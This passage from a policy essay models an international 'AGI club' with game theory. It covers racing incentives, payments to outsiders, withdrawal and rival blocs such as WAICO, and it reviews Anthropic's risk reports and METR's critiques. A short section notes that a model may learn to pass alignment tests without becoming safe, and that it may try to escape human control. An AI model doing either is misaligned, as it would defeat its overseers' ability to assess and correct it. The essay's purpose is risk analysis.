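In the case where all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by d and has chosen safety level s, and the runner-up's enmity is e. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. This level rises in proportion to the lead and falls as enmity grows. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4.

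In the model, extra teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about the teams' capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp on safety.

This work was theoretical, written years before current systems existed, and its numbers were never meant as forecasts. It assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, so only the winner's safety counts. That assumption matters a great deal for an AGI club, because in the formula for P, a losing outsider that continues its programme is as dangerous as before. A large lead might therefore make the club very careful but leave most of the total risk in place.

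Whether a large lead makes the outsider careful depends on how bad the outsider thinks losing would be. Suppose it values winning at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Careful development has no risk of catastrophe, and reckless development has a 20 percent risk. If no catastrophe happens, recklessness raises the outsider's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent in a close race, and from zero to 5 percent when it is far behind. The table gives its expected payoffs.

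| How the outsider values losing | Close race, careful | Close race, reckless | Far behind, careful | Far behind, reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.04 |

An outsider that would find losing tolerable is slightly better off being reckless in a close race but better off being careful once it has fallen far behind, so a bigger club lead reduces the risk from that outsider. An outsider that expects losing to be as bad as a catastrophe has no reason to be careful, so it is reckless in both cases.

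*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds the possibility of an agreement. It models two rival powers that have agreed to restrict AI, either of which could cheat in secret and set off a race. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, while losing the race and a shared catastrophe both have a value of 0. Cheating is worthwhile only if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the cheater's chance of winning, exceeds 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should cheat only if it thinks it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold stays near 74 percent only if the chance of catastrophe is about one in three.

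So a shared danger can restrain rivals if both believe in it. A lead raises the leader's chance of winning and so tempts it to break the agreement, while the state that is behind has less reason to do so.

Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.25 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold drops to 69 percent, and cheating on an agreement becomes slightly more attractive because starting a race is less frightening. The table above shows the opposite effect because the race there is already under way, and a tolerable defeat makes a state that is far behind less desperate.

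### When the club sets an example

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. They reject the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because this view leaves out most of the risks of racing and because states can influence each other's choices. If the view were correct, the club's behaviour would not affect whether an outsider races.

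Amodei hopes that the influence can be good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI carefully and still succeed, and companies come to compete on safety. In an October reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier.

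Such effects could outweigh anything the club does to its own risk. In the starting case, if the club's example lowered each outsider's risk from 5 to 4 percent, P would fall from 15.1 to 12.4 percent, three times the improvement from making the club perfectly safe. If the club's progress alarmed the outsiders and each one's risk rose to 6 percent, P would be 17.8 percent. The club could even raise the total risk by being careful. Suppose it slowed down and cut its own risk to zero, but the three outsiders saw a chance to catch up and rushed, raising each one's risk to 6 percent. P would then be 16.9 percent, higher than at the start.

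A race to the top on safety is more plausible between companies than between states. Anthropic and its American competitors share customers, employees and regulators, any of whom can demand that one firm match another's precautions. A government laboratory in a rival state may not be accountable to any of these groups.

### How much time a pause buys

A club that wants to lower its own risk needs time, and a recent decision by Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is to get. At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed a model's pretraining by six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

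Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that delaying the training run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Restricting the use of new models for research has a larger effect in the same kind of modelling. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland reports that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model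 for the arrival of superintelligence and found a delay of about four months. They explain that even this delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The 2-to-3-day estimate shows that the length of an announced pause can be a very poor guide to the time gained, so a club would have to check closely which activities its members had actually stopped. But the estimate covers only one company postponing one stage of its work. If every laboratory in a club of states stopped its research together, that might gain far more time. The estimate also doesn't address the chance of a catastrophe or how a rival government would react.

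Outsiders can also keep developing AI at full speed while the club slows down, unless something such as a shortage of chips holds them back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, a slowdown in one country is not enough, and some international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that domestic measures could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright.

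Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. If a year or two is enough, a club with a lead of that length could do the work before outsiders caught up. If it takes a decade, the club will have to accept more risk from its own systems, let outsiders overtake it, or reach an agreement with them.

### How little anyone knows about p

The example began by assuming that the club's risk was 1 percent. No developer can currently justify a number like that, not even those that publish the most about their safety work.

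Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives most of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. According to the report, the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from very low to low.

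METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They found the company's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

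The reason given for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. A risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve, unless safety work improves as well. An AGI club would, by definition, be building much stronger models, so today's rating is weak evidence of what the club's p would be.

METR's other reviews support this. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted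 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

Better access would not solve the whole problem because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to pass the tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months.

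In the example, uncertainty about the club's risk affects P less than uncertainty about the outsiders' risk. If the club's risk is between 0.1 and 5 percent, P is between 14.3 and 18.5 percent. If the club's risk is 1 percent but each outsider's is between 1 and 10 percent, P is between 3.9 and 27.8 percent. The outsiders' risk is also likely to be harder to estimate, because a secretive state is unlikely to give an independent evaluator even the access that METR had.

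The example also assumed that the club was five times safer than each outsider. A club's members may well believe this, but nobody has measured it. If the club's true risk were also 5 percent, cutting it to 1 percent would lower the total as much as doing the same for an outsider, and the club could do it without anyone else's consent.

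## How danger from outside changes the incentives to join and to admit

An AGI club grows only if an outsider wants to join and the members want to let it in. The risk from the outsider's AI matters much less to the outsider's decision than to the members', because most of the damage would fall on other countries.

### The two decisions

An outsider that joins receives the benefits of membership, B, and pays a cost of restraint, C, meaning whatever it gives up by following the club's rules. If it stays out, it makes a private gain, G, from developing AI as it likes. But its programme then has a probability r of causing a catastrophe, which would do d units of damage to the outsider itself. The outsider joins if

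B − C > G − rd

The same catastrophe would do D units of damage to the members. Admitting the outsider costs them A, which covers inspecting its laboratories, giving it access to the club's models and running the risk that it misuses them. The members gain from admitting it if

rD > A

Both rules assume that joining ends the risk from the outsider's programme. They leave out the risk from the club's own AI, which the outsider faces whether or not it joins.

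Suppose, in arbitrary units, that an outsider would gain 4 from membership and lose 1 through restraint, while its private gain from going alone would be 6. The risk of a catastrophe is 5 percent, and the outsider would lose 20 in one and the members 200. The members would lose 3 by admitting the outsider.

The outsider gets 4 − 1 = 3 if it joins. If it stays out, it gets 6 minus 5 percent of 20, which is 5, so it stays out. If it joined, the members would avoid an expected loss of 10 but lose 3, for a net gain of 7, and the outsider would lose 2. Any payment from the members between 2 and 7 would therefore leave both sides better off, and bargaining would determine the amount.

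Without a payment, the outsider refuses to join, even though joining would make the world 5 units better off, because it would bear only 20 of the 220 units of damage. If it counted all 220, going alone would be worth 6 − 11 = −5, and it would choose to join.

If the damage to members doubled to 400, they would be willing to pay up to 17 instead of 7, but the outsider would still be comparing 3 against 5. It would join without payment only if the damage to itself exceeded 60. A catastrophe that ruined the outsider along with everyone else could well do that much damage, so a government that believes in such a catastrophe has a strong reason to join. It is harder to get a government to join if the catastrophe would fall mainly on others, or if the government doesn't believe in the danger.

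An outsider that puts the risk at zero values going alone at 6 and wants 3 to join, compared with 2 if it accepted the risk. The difference is small because an outsider ignores most of the damage even when it accepts the risk. Disbelief among the members matters more, because if they put the risk below 1.5 percent, they won't admit the outsider even if it asks for nothing.

| Risk from the outsider | Outsider's payoff if it joins | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Least it would accept to join | Most the members would pay |
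|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 5.8 | 2.8 | Nothing |
| 2% | 3 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | Nothing | 37 |

A deal becomes possible once the risk reaches about 2.7 percent. From there up to 15 percent, the members want the outsider to join but have to pay it to do so. Above 15 percent, the outsider joins without payment.

### Weaker assumptions

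Joining might reduce the risk without ending it. If the new member's programme still had a 1 percent risk, the outsider would want at least 2.2 to join and the members would pay at most 5, so a deal would still be possible. If the remaining risk were above about 2.3 percent, no payment would suit both sides. In this example, membership has to cut the risk by more than half to be worth paying for, so a club whose rules do little for safety should not pay anyone to accept them.

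The outsider might also be ahead of the club. Aarne and Petrie apply their model of two rival powers to the decision whether to sign an agreement. Although a lead makes an agreement less attractive, they find that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning a race might still sign if it took the danger seriously enough. If it refused, the trailing state could offer concessions. So a club that had fallen behind the strongest outsider would have to offer it better terms, even though the club would have less to give.

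With several outsiders, the value of admitting one can depend on whether the others are admitted too. In the earlier case of a shared cause, there was a 10 percent chance that alignment was very hard, and each of three outsiders then had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the members lose 200 in a catastrophe, however many developers fail, admitting the first outsider would avert an expected loss of only 2.25, less than the admission cost of 3. Admitting the second would avert a further 4.5, and admitting the third a further 9.

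The members would therefore refuse the first outsider if they considered it on its own, although admitting all three would gain them 6.75. Each outsider would want about 2.1 to join with the other two, so the three together would use up 6.3 of that gain. If the risks were independent, each outsider would be worth admitting separately.

### Harm from the club and harm from outsiders

Economists who study coalitions usually ask how a coalition's growth affects the states that remain outside it. *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) calls this effect a positive externality when a new member leaves no remaining outsider worse off and at least one better off. A negative externality is the reverse. Firms outside a price cartel enjoy a positive externality because they can sell at the cartel's higher price without cutting their own output.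 Countries outside a customs union may suffer a negative one if the union puts a common tariff on their goods.

The economist Sang-Seung Yi used this distinction in the late 1990s to organise the study of which coalitions form. *Stable Organizations with Externalities* (Currarini, 2002) credits Yi with relating the make-up of stable coalitions to the sign of the externality. Eyckmans and Finus summarise the wider literature as showing that positive externalities encourage free-riding and lead to small coalitions, while negative ones encourage outsiders to join and lead to large coalitions. The small coalition paradox in climate policy is an example of the pattern for positive externalities.

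An AGI club would have both kinds of effect on outsiders. Its members' caution would make everyone safer, including states that never join, but its exclusive trade and growing military strength may leave outsiders poorer and more exposed. Eyckmans and Finus put a problem in one class or the other only if every possible enlargement has the same kind of effect, so neither prediction applies directly to an AGI club.

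Outside risk is an externality that outsiders impose on the club. It determines how much the members want to admit a state, but adds very little to that state's wish to join. A prediction based only on the club's effect on outsiders would omit this risk entirely.

Ending one outsider's risk also helps the remaining outsiders. Suppose there are two outsiders like the one in the example, with independent risks. When one joins, the other's expected loss falls by 1 unit without it doing anything. Its own choice is still between 3 units inside and 5 outside, because the extra unit of safety is added to both. Dangerous programmes therefore make a large club more valuable to the world without making outsiders more willing to join, and Yi's classification would place this part of the problem among the cases where coalitions stay small.

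If a club hurts outsiders more as it grows, each state that joins could make the others more willing to join. Suppose there are three outsiders, and each new member makes staying out 1 unit worse for the rest. The first needs a payment of 2 to join, the second needs 1, and the third is indifferent between joining and staying out without any payment. This calculation assumes the risk stays at 5 percent, but a state that sees its position getting worse may speed up its programme instead of joining, particularly if it expects the club to dominate it.

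A bigger club may be unstable even if it would be better for its members as a group. Eyckmans and Finus call a coalition potentially internally stable if it produces enough to give every member at least what that member could get by leaving. The test covers existing members as well as the newcomer. In the example, the members gain 7 together, but a member that would do better outside could still leave and let the rest do the work.

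How members divide their gains can determine whether any coalition is stable. Eyckmans and Finus test several standard sharing rules in a four-player example. Under two of them, the Shapley value (which rewards each player for what it adds on average) and an equal split of the surplus, no coalition is stable. Their own scheme first gives every member what it could get by leaving, then divides the rest. If the coalition has enough to give every member that amount, it is internally stable however the members divide the remainder.

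### When the least careful state sets the level

AI safety resembles a weakest-link problem when developers' failures share a cause. Caparrós and Finus study agreements on such problems using a model in which each state chooses and pays for its own level of protection.

If all the states are identical, they all want the same level and can reach it without an agreement. Membership changes nothing, so every coalition is stable, from two states to all of them. By contrast, identical countries form only tiny coalitions over emissions cuts.

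The result assumes that the states settle on the best possible level. If everyone else provides less, no state gains by providing more, so a low level can persist even though all would prefer a higher one. Caparrós and Finus report experiments in which small groups sometimes reached the best level but larger groups did worse. Identical states might therefore still want an agreement to assure each other that nobody will fall short.

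The problem is more serious when states are unequal. The state that wants the least protection sets the level for all, so a coalition can raise the level only if that state is a member. But that state already has the level it prefers, and joining would make it provide more than it wants. Caparrós and Finus show that without payments between members, no coalition that improves on the uncoordinated level is stable, while with suitable payments at least one always is. Similarly, the outsider in the running example loses 2 by joining unless somebody compensates it.

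In one numerical case, four states value protection at 4, 5, 5 and 10. On their own they would choose levels of 8, 8.33, 8.33 and 9.09, but without an agreement all four end up at 8, the lowest of these. A full agreement would raise the level to 8.57. The state that values protection most would lose 2.5 by leaving the agreement, while the other three's gains from leaving, each calculated separately, add up to 1.2. That state could therefore compensate the others for staying and still be better off.

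A coalition of only the three less concerned states is unstable, even with payments, because the least concerned would gain 0.14 by leaving and the other two together have only 0.08 at stake. The coalition of all four is more stable than this smaller one, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for emissions cuts. Stability depends on whether the coalition includes a state with enough at stake to pay the others to stay.

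Yet the full agreement raises the four states' combined payoff by less than half a percent. This illustrates what Caparrós and Finus, following Scott Barrett, call the paradox of cooperation, in which the differences between states that make an agreement stable also tend to leave little to gain from it. Differences favour stability most when several states want slightly less protection than average and one wants far more, and least when a single state lags far behind the rest.

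Suppose the four states value protection at 3, 7, 7 and 7 instead, which keeps the average the same. A full agreement would now produce three and a half times the gain, but it would not last. The laggard would gain 2.3 by leaving. Each of the others would lose only 0.12 by leaving, because the remaining two would go on paying the laggard to keep the level of protection almost as high. Even together, the three have too little to lose to offer the laggard enough to stay.

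A smaller coalition does hold in this case. If just one of the three concerned states made an agreement with the laggard, it would lose a great deal by leaving, since nobody else would be paying. The two would raise the level to 8.33 and capture about 95 percent of the possible gain, while the other two benefited without paying. Caparrós and Finus say that the paradox doesn't hold for every change in the states' interests, and this case suggests that it can be more of a problem for universal agreements than for smaller ones that are still useful.

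An AGI club may well face something like the 3, 7, 7, 7 pattern, with several cautious states and one that is much less cautious. If so, the useful deal is between the less cautious state and whichever member has the most to lose from an accident there. However, the model leaves out distrust and rivalry, and a government might refuse to pay a competitor even when it would gain from doing so.

### Which states must be covered

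A club cannot keep out the harm from an outsider's AI, but the decision rules still support admitting only some states. A state with no AI programme poses no outside risk, so admitting it averts nothing and leaves the members 3 worse off. Admitting ten such states would leave them 30 worse off.

They would also be the easiest to recruit. A state that gains nothing from going alone compares 3 inside with 0 outside, and it joins without any payment. The states keenest to join are therefore likely to be those whose membership does least for safety, and a long list of members says little about how much risk the club has removed. (A club may have other reasons to admit them, such as minerals, votes in international bodies or fairness.)

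Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a membership closer to what the rules imply. China and the members of NATO sign an agreement limiting the computing power used in any one training run, while a few states with much less but still significant capability stay out. Finke expects the signatories to press the rest to join, because the risk is to all of humanity, and thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier development would eventually sign. That membership would include the two states that matter most, though it would be far from universal.

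Choosing members by danger can conflict with choosing them by values. The study *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* compares fifteen international AI initiatives and finds that those that screen members for shared values give the most weight to rights and safety. Examples are the Group of Seven's AI process and the Council of Europe's AI convention. A safety club that screened members this way would leave out China, whatever China's laboratories were doing. Members might still prefer this if they feared what an autocracy would do with their models more than what it would do without them. In the decision rule, that fear is part of the admission cost. If the admission cost for a particular state were more than 10, members would do better to leave it out and bear the risk.

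The set of dangerous states will also grow if training costs keep falling. Aarne and Petrie point out that a limit on computing power has the same problem, because better algorithms could make training runs below the limit dangerous. Once a state has the chips, it can become dangerous quickly. According to Finke, the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

A club therefore has a reason to admit some states before they become dangerous. Suppose a state poses no risk today and would gain 1 by going alone but 3 by joining, so it will join without payment. If the club waits until the state could gain 6 alone at a 5 percent risk, it will have to pay the state at least 2 to join. Early admission requires no payment at first, but it protects the club only if the state stays once it could gain by leaving.

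The members also have to guess which states will become dangerous, and admitting all the candidates could be a greater burden than paying the few that do become dangerous. A club could reduce this burden by offering states without programmes a lighter form of membership. These states would promise not to host dangerous development and to report large purchases of chips, in return for some benefits but not the most sensitive models. The members would then have less to inspect and would risk less.

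### Rival clubs

The decision rules so far let an outsider either join the club or go alone, but it may also be able to join a different club. Eyckmans and Finus allow only one coalition at a time, so their results don't cover this case.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is the closest current example. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African countries. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*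 (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

WAICO is open by design to any sovereign state and is not building a shared frontier model, so it is not an AGI club. The study of WAICO describes it as having no test of values and an agenda centred on development, a combination the study found in no other established body. China has still attached some benefits to it. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, new centres for applying AI, and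 a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries.

Offers like these increase the benefits an American-led club must provide to get an outsider to join. In the example, a rival that gave the outsider 2 units of benefit and asked for no restraint would raise the value of staying out from 5 to 7. The outsider would then want at least 4 to join instead of 2. If the rival's offer were worth more than 5, the outsider would want more than the 7 that members are willing to give, and no deal would be possible. Two clubs competing for the same state might also relax their safety rules to attract it, since reducing the burden of restraint works as well as increasing the benefit.

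Rivals can also make it harder for a club to withhold benefits from outsiders. In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, an earlier version of their paper, Caparrós and Finus distinguish goods that are excludable by nature from those that are excludable because society has set up and enforces property rights. Access to an AI model depends largely on rules, and a rival with a comparable model can give its own away. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that Washington and Beijing can separate their hardware supply chains but that software spreads too easily for a complete split. If so, access to chips will remain a strong inducement to join for longer than access to models.

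A rival club isn't necessarily bad for safety. If it imposed strict rules that cut the outsider's risk from 5 to 1 percent, the first club would have only 2 units of expected damage left to avert, less than the admission cost of 3, and so no reason to recruit the state. WAICO's founding agreement includes safe development among its aims, but that is much weaker than an inspected limit on training. Until WAICO has rules that bind its members' laboratories, it is safest to assume that joining it leaves a state's outside risk unchanged.

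Most WAICO members add little to that risk for now, and the capability that would most worry an American-led club is in China. The contest for the other members is therefore mainly about influence, markets and minerals. Some of them could still become dangerous later, or host laboratories that move abroad to escape regulation. An agreement between the United States and China would do far more for safety than winning over a dozen states that cannot train frontier models.

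Many governments would prefer not to choose between the American and Chinese blocs. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) describes countries trying to draw on the strengths of both without alienating either. Kazakhstan belongs both to WAICO and to the American-led Pax Silica. The leaked American letter to partner states would rule out belonging to both, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that the letter turns Pax Silica into a loyalty test.

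Barring members from joining a rival club makes sense if they fear that technology will leak to it. But this has a serious drawback for outside risk, because a state that must choose may leave the stricter club, while a state in both is still bound by the safety rules of each. If the aim is to cover every dangerous programme, a club should care much more about whether a state follows its rules and lets inspectors in than about what else it has joined.

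### Members that leave

A member that withdraws may be more dangerous than it was before it joined. Suppose the outsider in the example joins for a payment of 3. It now gets 6 inside and would get 5 outside, so it stays. But if the club's chips and know-how raise the private gain it could make alone from 6 to 8, it would get 7 outside, so it would leave. The members would then face the expected loss of 10 again, from a programme that their own chips and know-how had improved. The departing state might also have learned to build AI more safely, which would reduce the loss.

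Aarne and Petrie describe a related danger in agreements that check what states do with their chips but don't physically restrict the chips. Members keep large amounts of computing power that they could turn to forbidden work at once, so the end of such an agreement could set off a faster and more dangerous race than the one it had prevented.

Whether a member wants to leave a coalition depends partly on whether it expects the others to stay together. Currarini explains that when a coalition helps outsiders, leaving is tempting if the remaining members would stay together, because the departing member can free-ride on them. If they would split up, it would have nothing to free-ride on. When a coalition hurts outsiders, a member is deterred from leaving if the others would stay together, but not if they would split up.

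Currarini compares a star network, in which every member is connected only through a central one, with a group in which all members are connected to each other. If the centre of a star leaves, the remaining members are no longer connected. When a club mainly harms outsiders, its centre therefore has the least to fear from leaving, because no club would remain to harm it. An American-led club that relied on exclusion would be poorly protected against an American withdrawal. Direct agreements among the other members would help, because the club could then survive the loss of any one member, but they could not replace the chips and models that the United States supplied.

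Treaties usually let states leave. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that they mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Some require the state to explain the extraordinary events that made it withdraw. Withdrawal can still be disputed. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

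Making it harder to leave also has drawbacks. Finke argues that governments will want a way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to break it. A member that cheats in secret may be worse than one that leaves openly, since the others don't know they need to prepare. Strict exit rules could also keep cautious states from joining.

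According to Finke, a signatory would most likely leave the agreement because of danger from outside it. A state that never signed, and had been well behind, might acquire enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and start building the data centre. The signatories would then fear losing their lead and want to lift their own restrictions. Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, matching the fastest data centre build so far, so that a signatory could respond before the outsider caught up. That is fairly short for a treaty. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, nearly three quarters had longer notice periods.

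A short notice period protects a member that feels threatened, but it also gives everyone else little time to persuade that member to stay or to prepare for its departure. One withdrawal may also lead to another. If an outsider's progress frightens one member into leaving, that member's unrestricted programme may frighten a second into following, and the risk to those who remain increases with each departure. Finke notes that with reliable monitoring of computing power, members could see an outsider's build-up coming and would need less freedom to leave quickly.

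## Expanding the club: payments, access and terms for non-members

Members of an AGI club can offer an outsider money, technology or guarantees to join or to give up dangerous development. In the running example, an outsider with a 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe wanted at least 2 units to join, and the members would pay up to 7. The members pay because they fear what the outsider might do, so an outsider that frightens them more can demand a larger payment.

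### Being paid not to sell

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses a similar kind of bargaining, in which a seller has one indivisible good and several possible buyers. If one buyer gets the good, the others suffer by an amount that depends on who they are and who got it. A buyer cannot avoid the harm by staying away from the sale, because a rival may still get the good.

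The seller can exploit this by warning each buyer that refusing to take part will send the good to the rival that buyer fears most. Each buyer will then pay any amount up to the harm it would suffer from that sale. If every possible sale would harm the other buyers by more in total than the good is worth to its new owner, the seller earns most by selling to nobody and collecting money from every buyer that fears a sale to a rival.

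Suppose one state would pay 5 for a weapon, while two others have no use for it but would each lose 10 if the first state got it. The seller earns 5 by selling the weapon, or 20 if the other two states each pay 10 to prevent the sale. If those two states would lose only 2 each, they would pay at most 4 in total, and the seller would do better to sell.

A seller can earn more from buyers' fear of a rival getting the good than from the value they place on having it. In one of the paper's examples with two buyers, the value each places on the good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the harm each would do to the other by getting it. The seller's best procedure earns about 1.11 on average, which is more than the highest value either buyer could place on the good. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the good pays 3/8 of a unit.

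Ukraine inspired the model. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. By one estimate, maintaining a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. Russia and the United States had no use for the weapons, but several other countries were interested in buying weapons or fissile material, and both powers badly wanted to prevent such sales.

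Ukraine agreed to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the missiles. The United States first pledged $175 million. In 1994 it provided $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling and a further $200 million, and Ukraine became the fourth-largest recipient of American aid. Russia was assumed to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine wanted $3 billion in total to finish the dismantling.

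That was less than the estimated cost of maintaining the arsenal for one year, so the payments seem to have reflected other countries' fears more than any money Ukraine was giving up. Ukraine's loss looks larger in hindsight. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain also gave it assurances about its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A state deciding whether to give up an AI programme in return for security promises will probably remember this.

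### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the model, nobody is harmed as long as the seller keeps the good. But an outsider's AI programme can cause a catastrophe without any sale, so members have to pay the outsider to stop its work at home. The model better fits a state that might sell the weights of a dangerous AI model to someone else.

A missile is a single object that a state can destroy in front of witnesses, but a state can delete an AI model and keep a copy, or sell one copy and then another. Its researchers will also still know how they trained the model.

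The model also assumes that the seller can bind itself to carry out its threats and promises. Jehiel and colleagues point out that without this assumption the seller's power is less certain, because it may depend on threats that the seller wouldn't want to carry out. An AI outsider's threat to go alone is believable as long as it would be better off doing so, as in the running example. But it may find it much harder to convince others that it won't restart its programme after taking the money.

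Club members have an advantage over most buyers in the model because they can bargain together. A seller with all the bargaining power would get the full 7 units from them. Jehiel and colleagues find that buyers who can pay each other can usually gain by colluding, although the seller can design terms that tempt some of them to defect. A united club might therefore get the price closer to 2. Its members would still have to agree on who pays, since each would prefer that the others did.

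### The price of a more dangerous outsider

If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the payment is halfway between the least the outsider would accept and the most the members would pay. At a 5 percent risk, those limits are 2 and 7, so the payment is 4.5. At 10 percent, they are 1 and 17, so the payment is 9. Besides the payment, the outsider gets the 3 units that membership is worth to it after the cost of restraint, and the members bear the admission cost of 3.

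| Case | Payment | Outsider's final payoff | Members' total cost with a deal | Members' expected loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 5% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| The risk is 10% | 9 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| The risk is 5%, but the members believe it is 10% | 9 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Each extra percentage point of risk adds 0.9 to the payment, so the outsider has an incentive to look dangerous. In the last row, the outsider has persuaded the members that the risk is twice its true size. They pay 12 to avoid an expected loss of 10, which leaves them worse off than if they had made no deal.

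The outsider could also make its programme actually more dangerous, perhaps just by cutting its safety work. If the talks then failed, it would be left with 4 instead of 5. If they succeeded, it would get 12 instead of 7.5. On average, it would gain from the extra danger if the talks had more than about an 18 percent chance of success.

States with no AI programme have a similar temptation. A state that joins without payment gets 3, but if it first built a programme like the outsider's, it could get 7.5. It would therefore be willing to spend up to 4.5 on a programme it never meant to finish.

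Above a 15 percent risk, the outsider would rather join for nothing than stay out, so the members could withdraw their offer and wait. But this works only if the outsider accepts the estimate. If it thinks the risk is zero, it will want at least 3 units to join, whatever the members believe. If the members put the risk at 20 percent, they would pay up to 37 units, and splitting the difference would give the outsider 20. So even a government that privately accepts the danger can profit by denying it.

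Competition between rival clubs could raise the price again. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) describes how, in the contest for the mineral-water company Perrier, the French firm BSN proposed handing control to a powerful rival, Nestlé, because it feared the Italian Agnelli group more. The paper shows that two buyers who fear each other can bid each other up when both would have done better to let a third buyer win. Suppose two clubs each value a state's membership at 2 but would lose 10 if the other club got it. Each would bid up to 12. If a third group could take the state in and each club would lose only 1, both might prefer that to paying 12.

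### Paying without rewarding danger

Members can't learn how dangerous an outsider is just by asking it. When buyers in Jehiel and colleagues' model know privately how much harm they would do to others, no selling procedure can use that knowledge, because the harm doesn't affect what a buyer is willing to pay. The seller has to go by the average harm. A club has a similar problem, because the risk from an outsider's AI barely affects the terms the outsider would accept. The club would have to inspect outsiders to tell careful ones from reckless ones.

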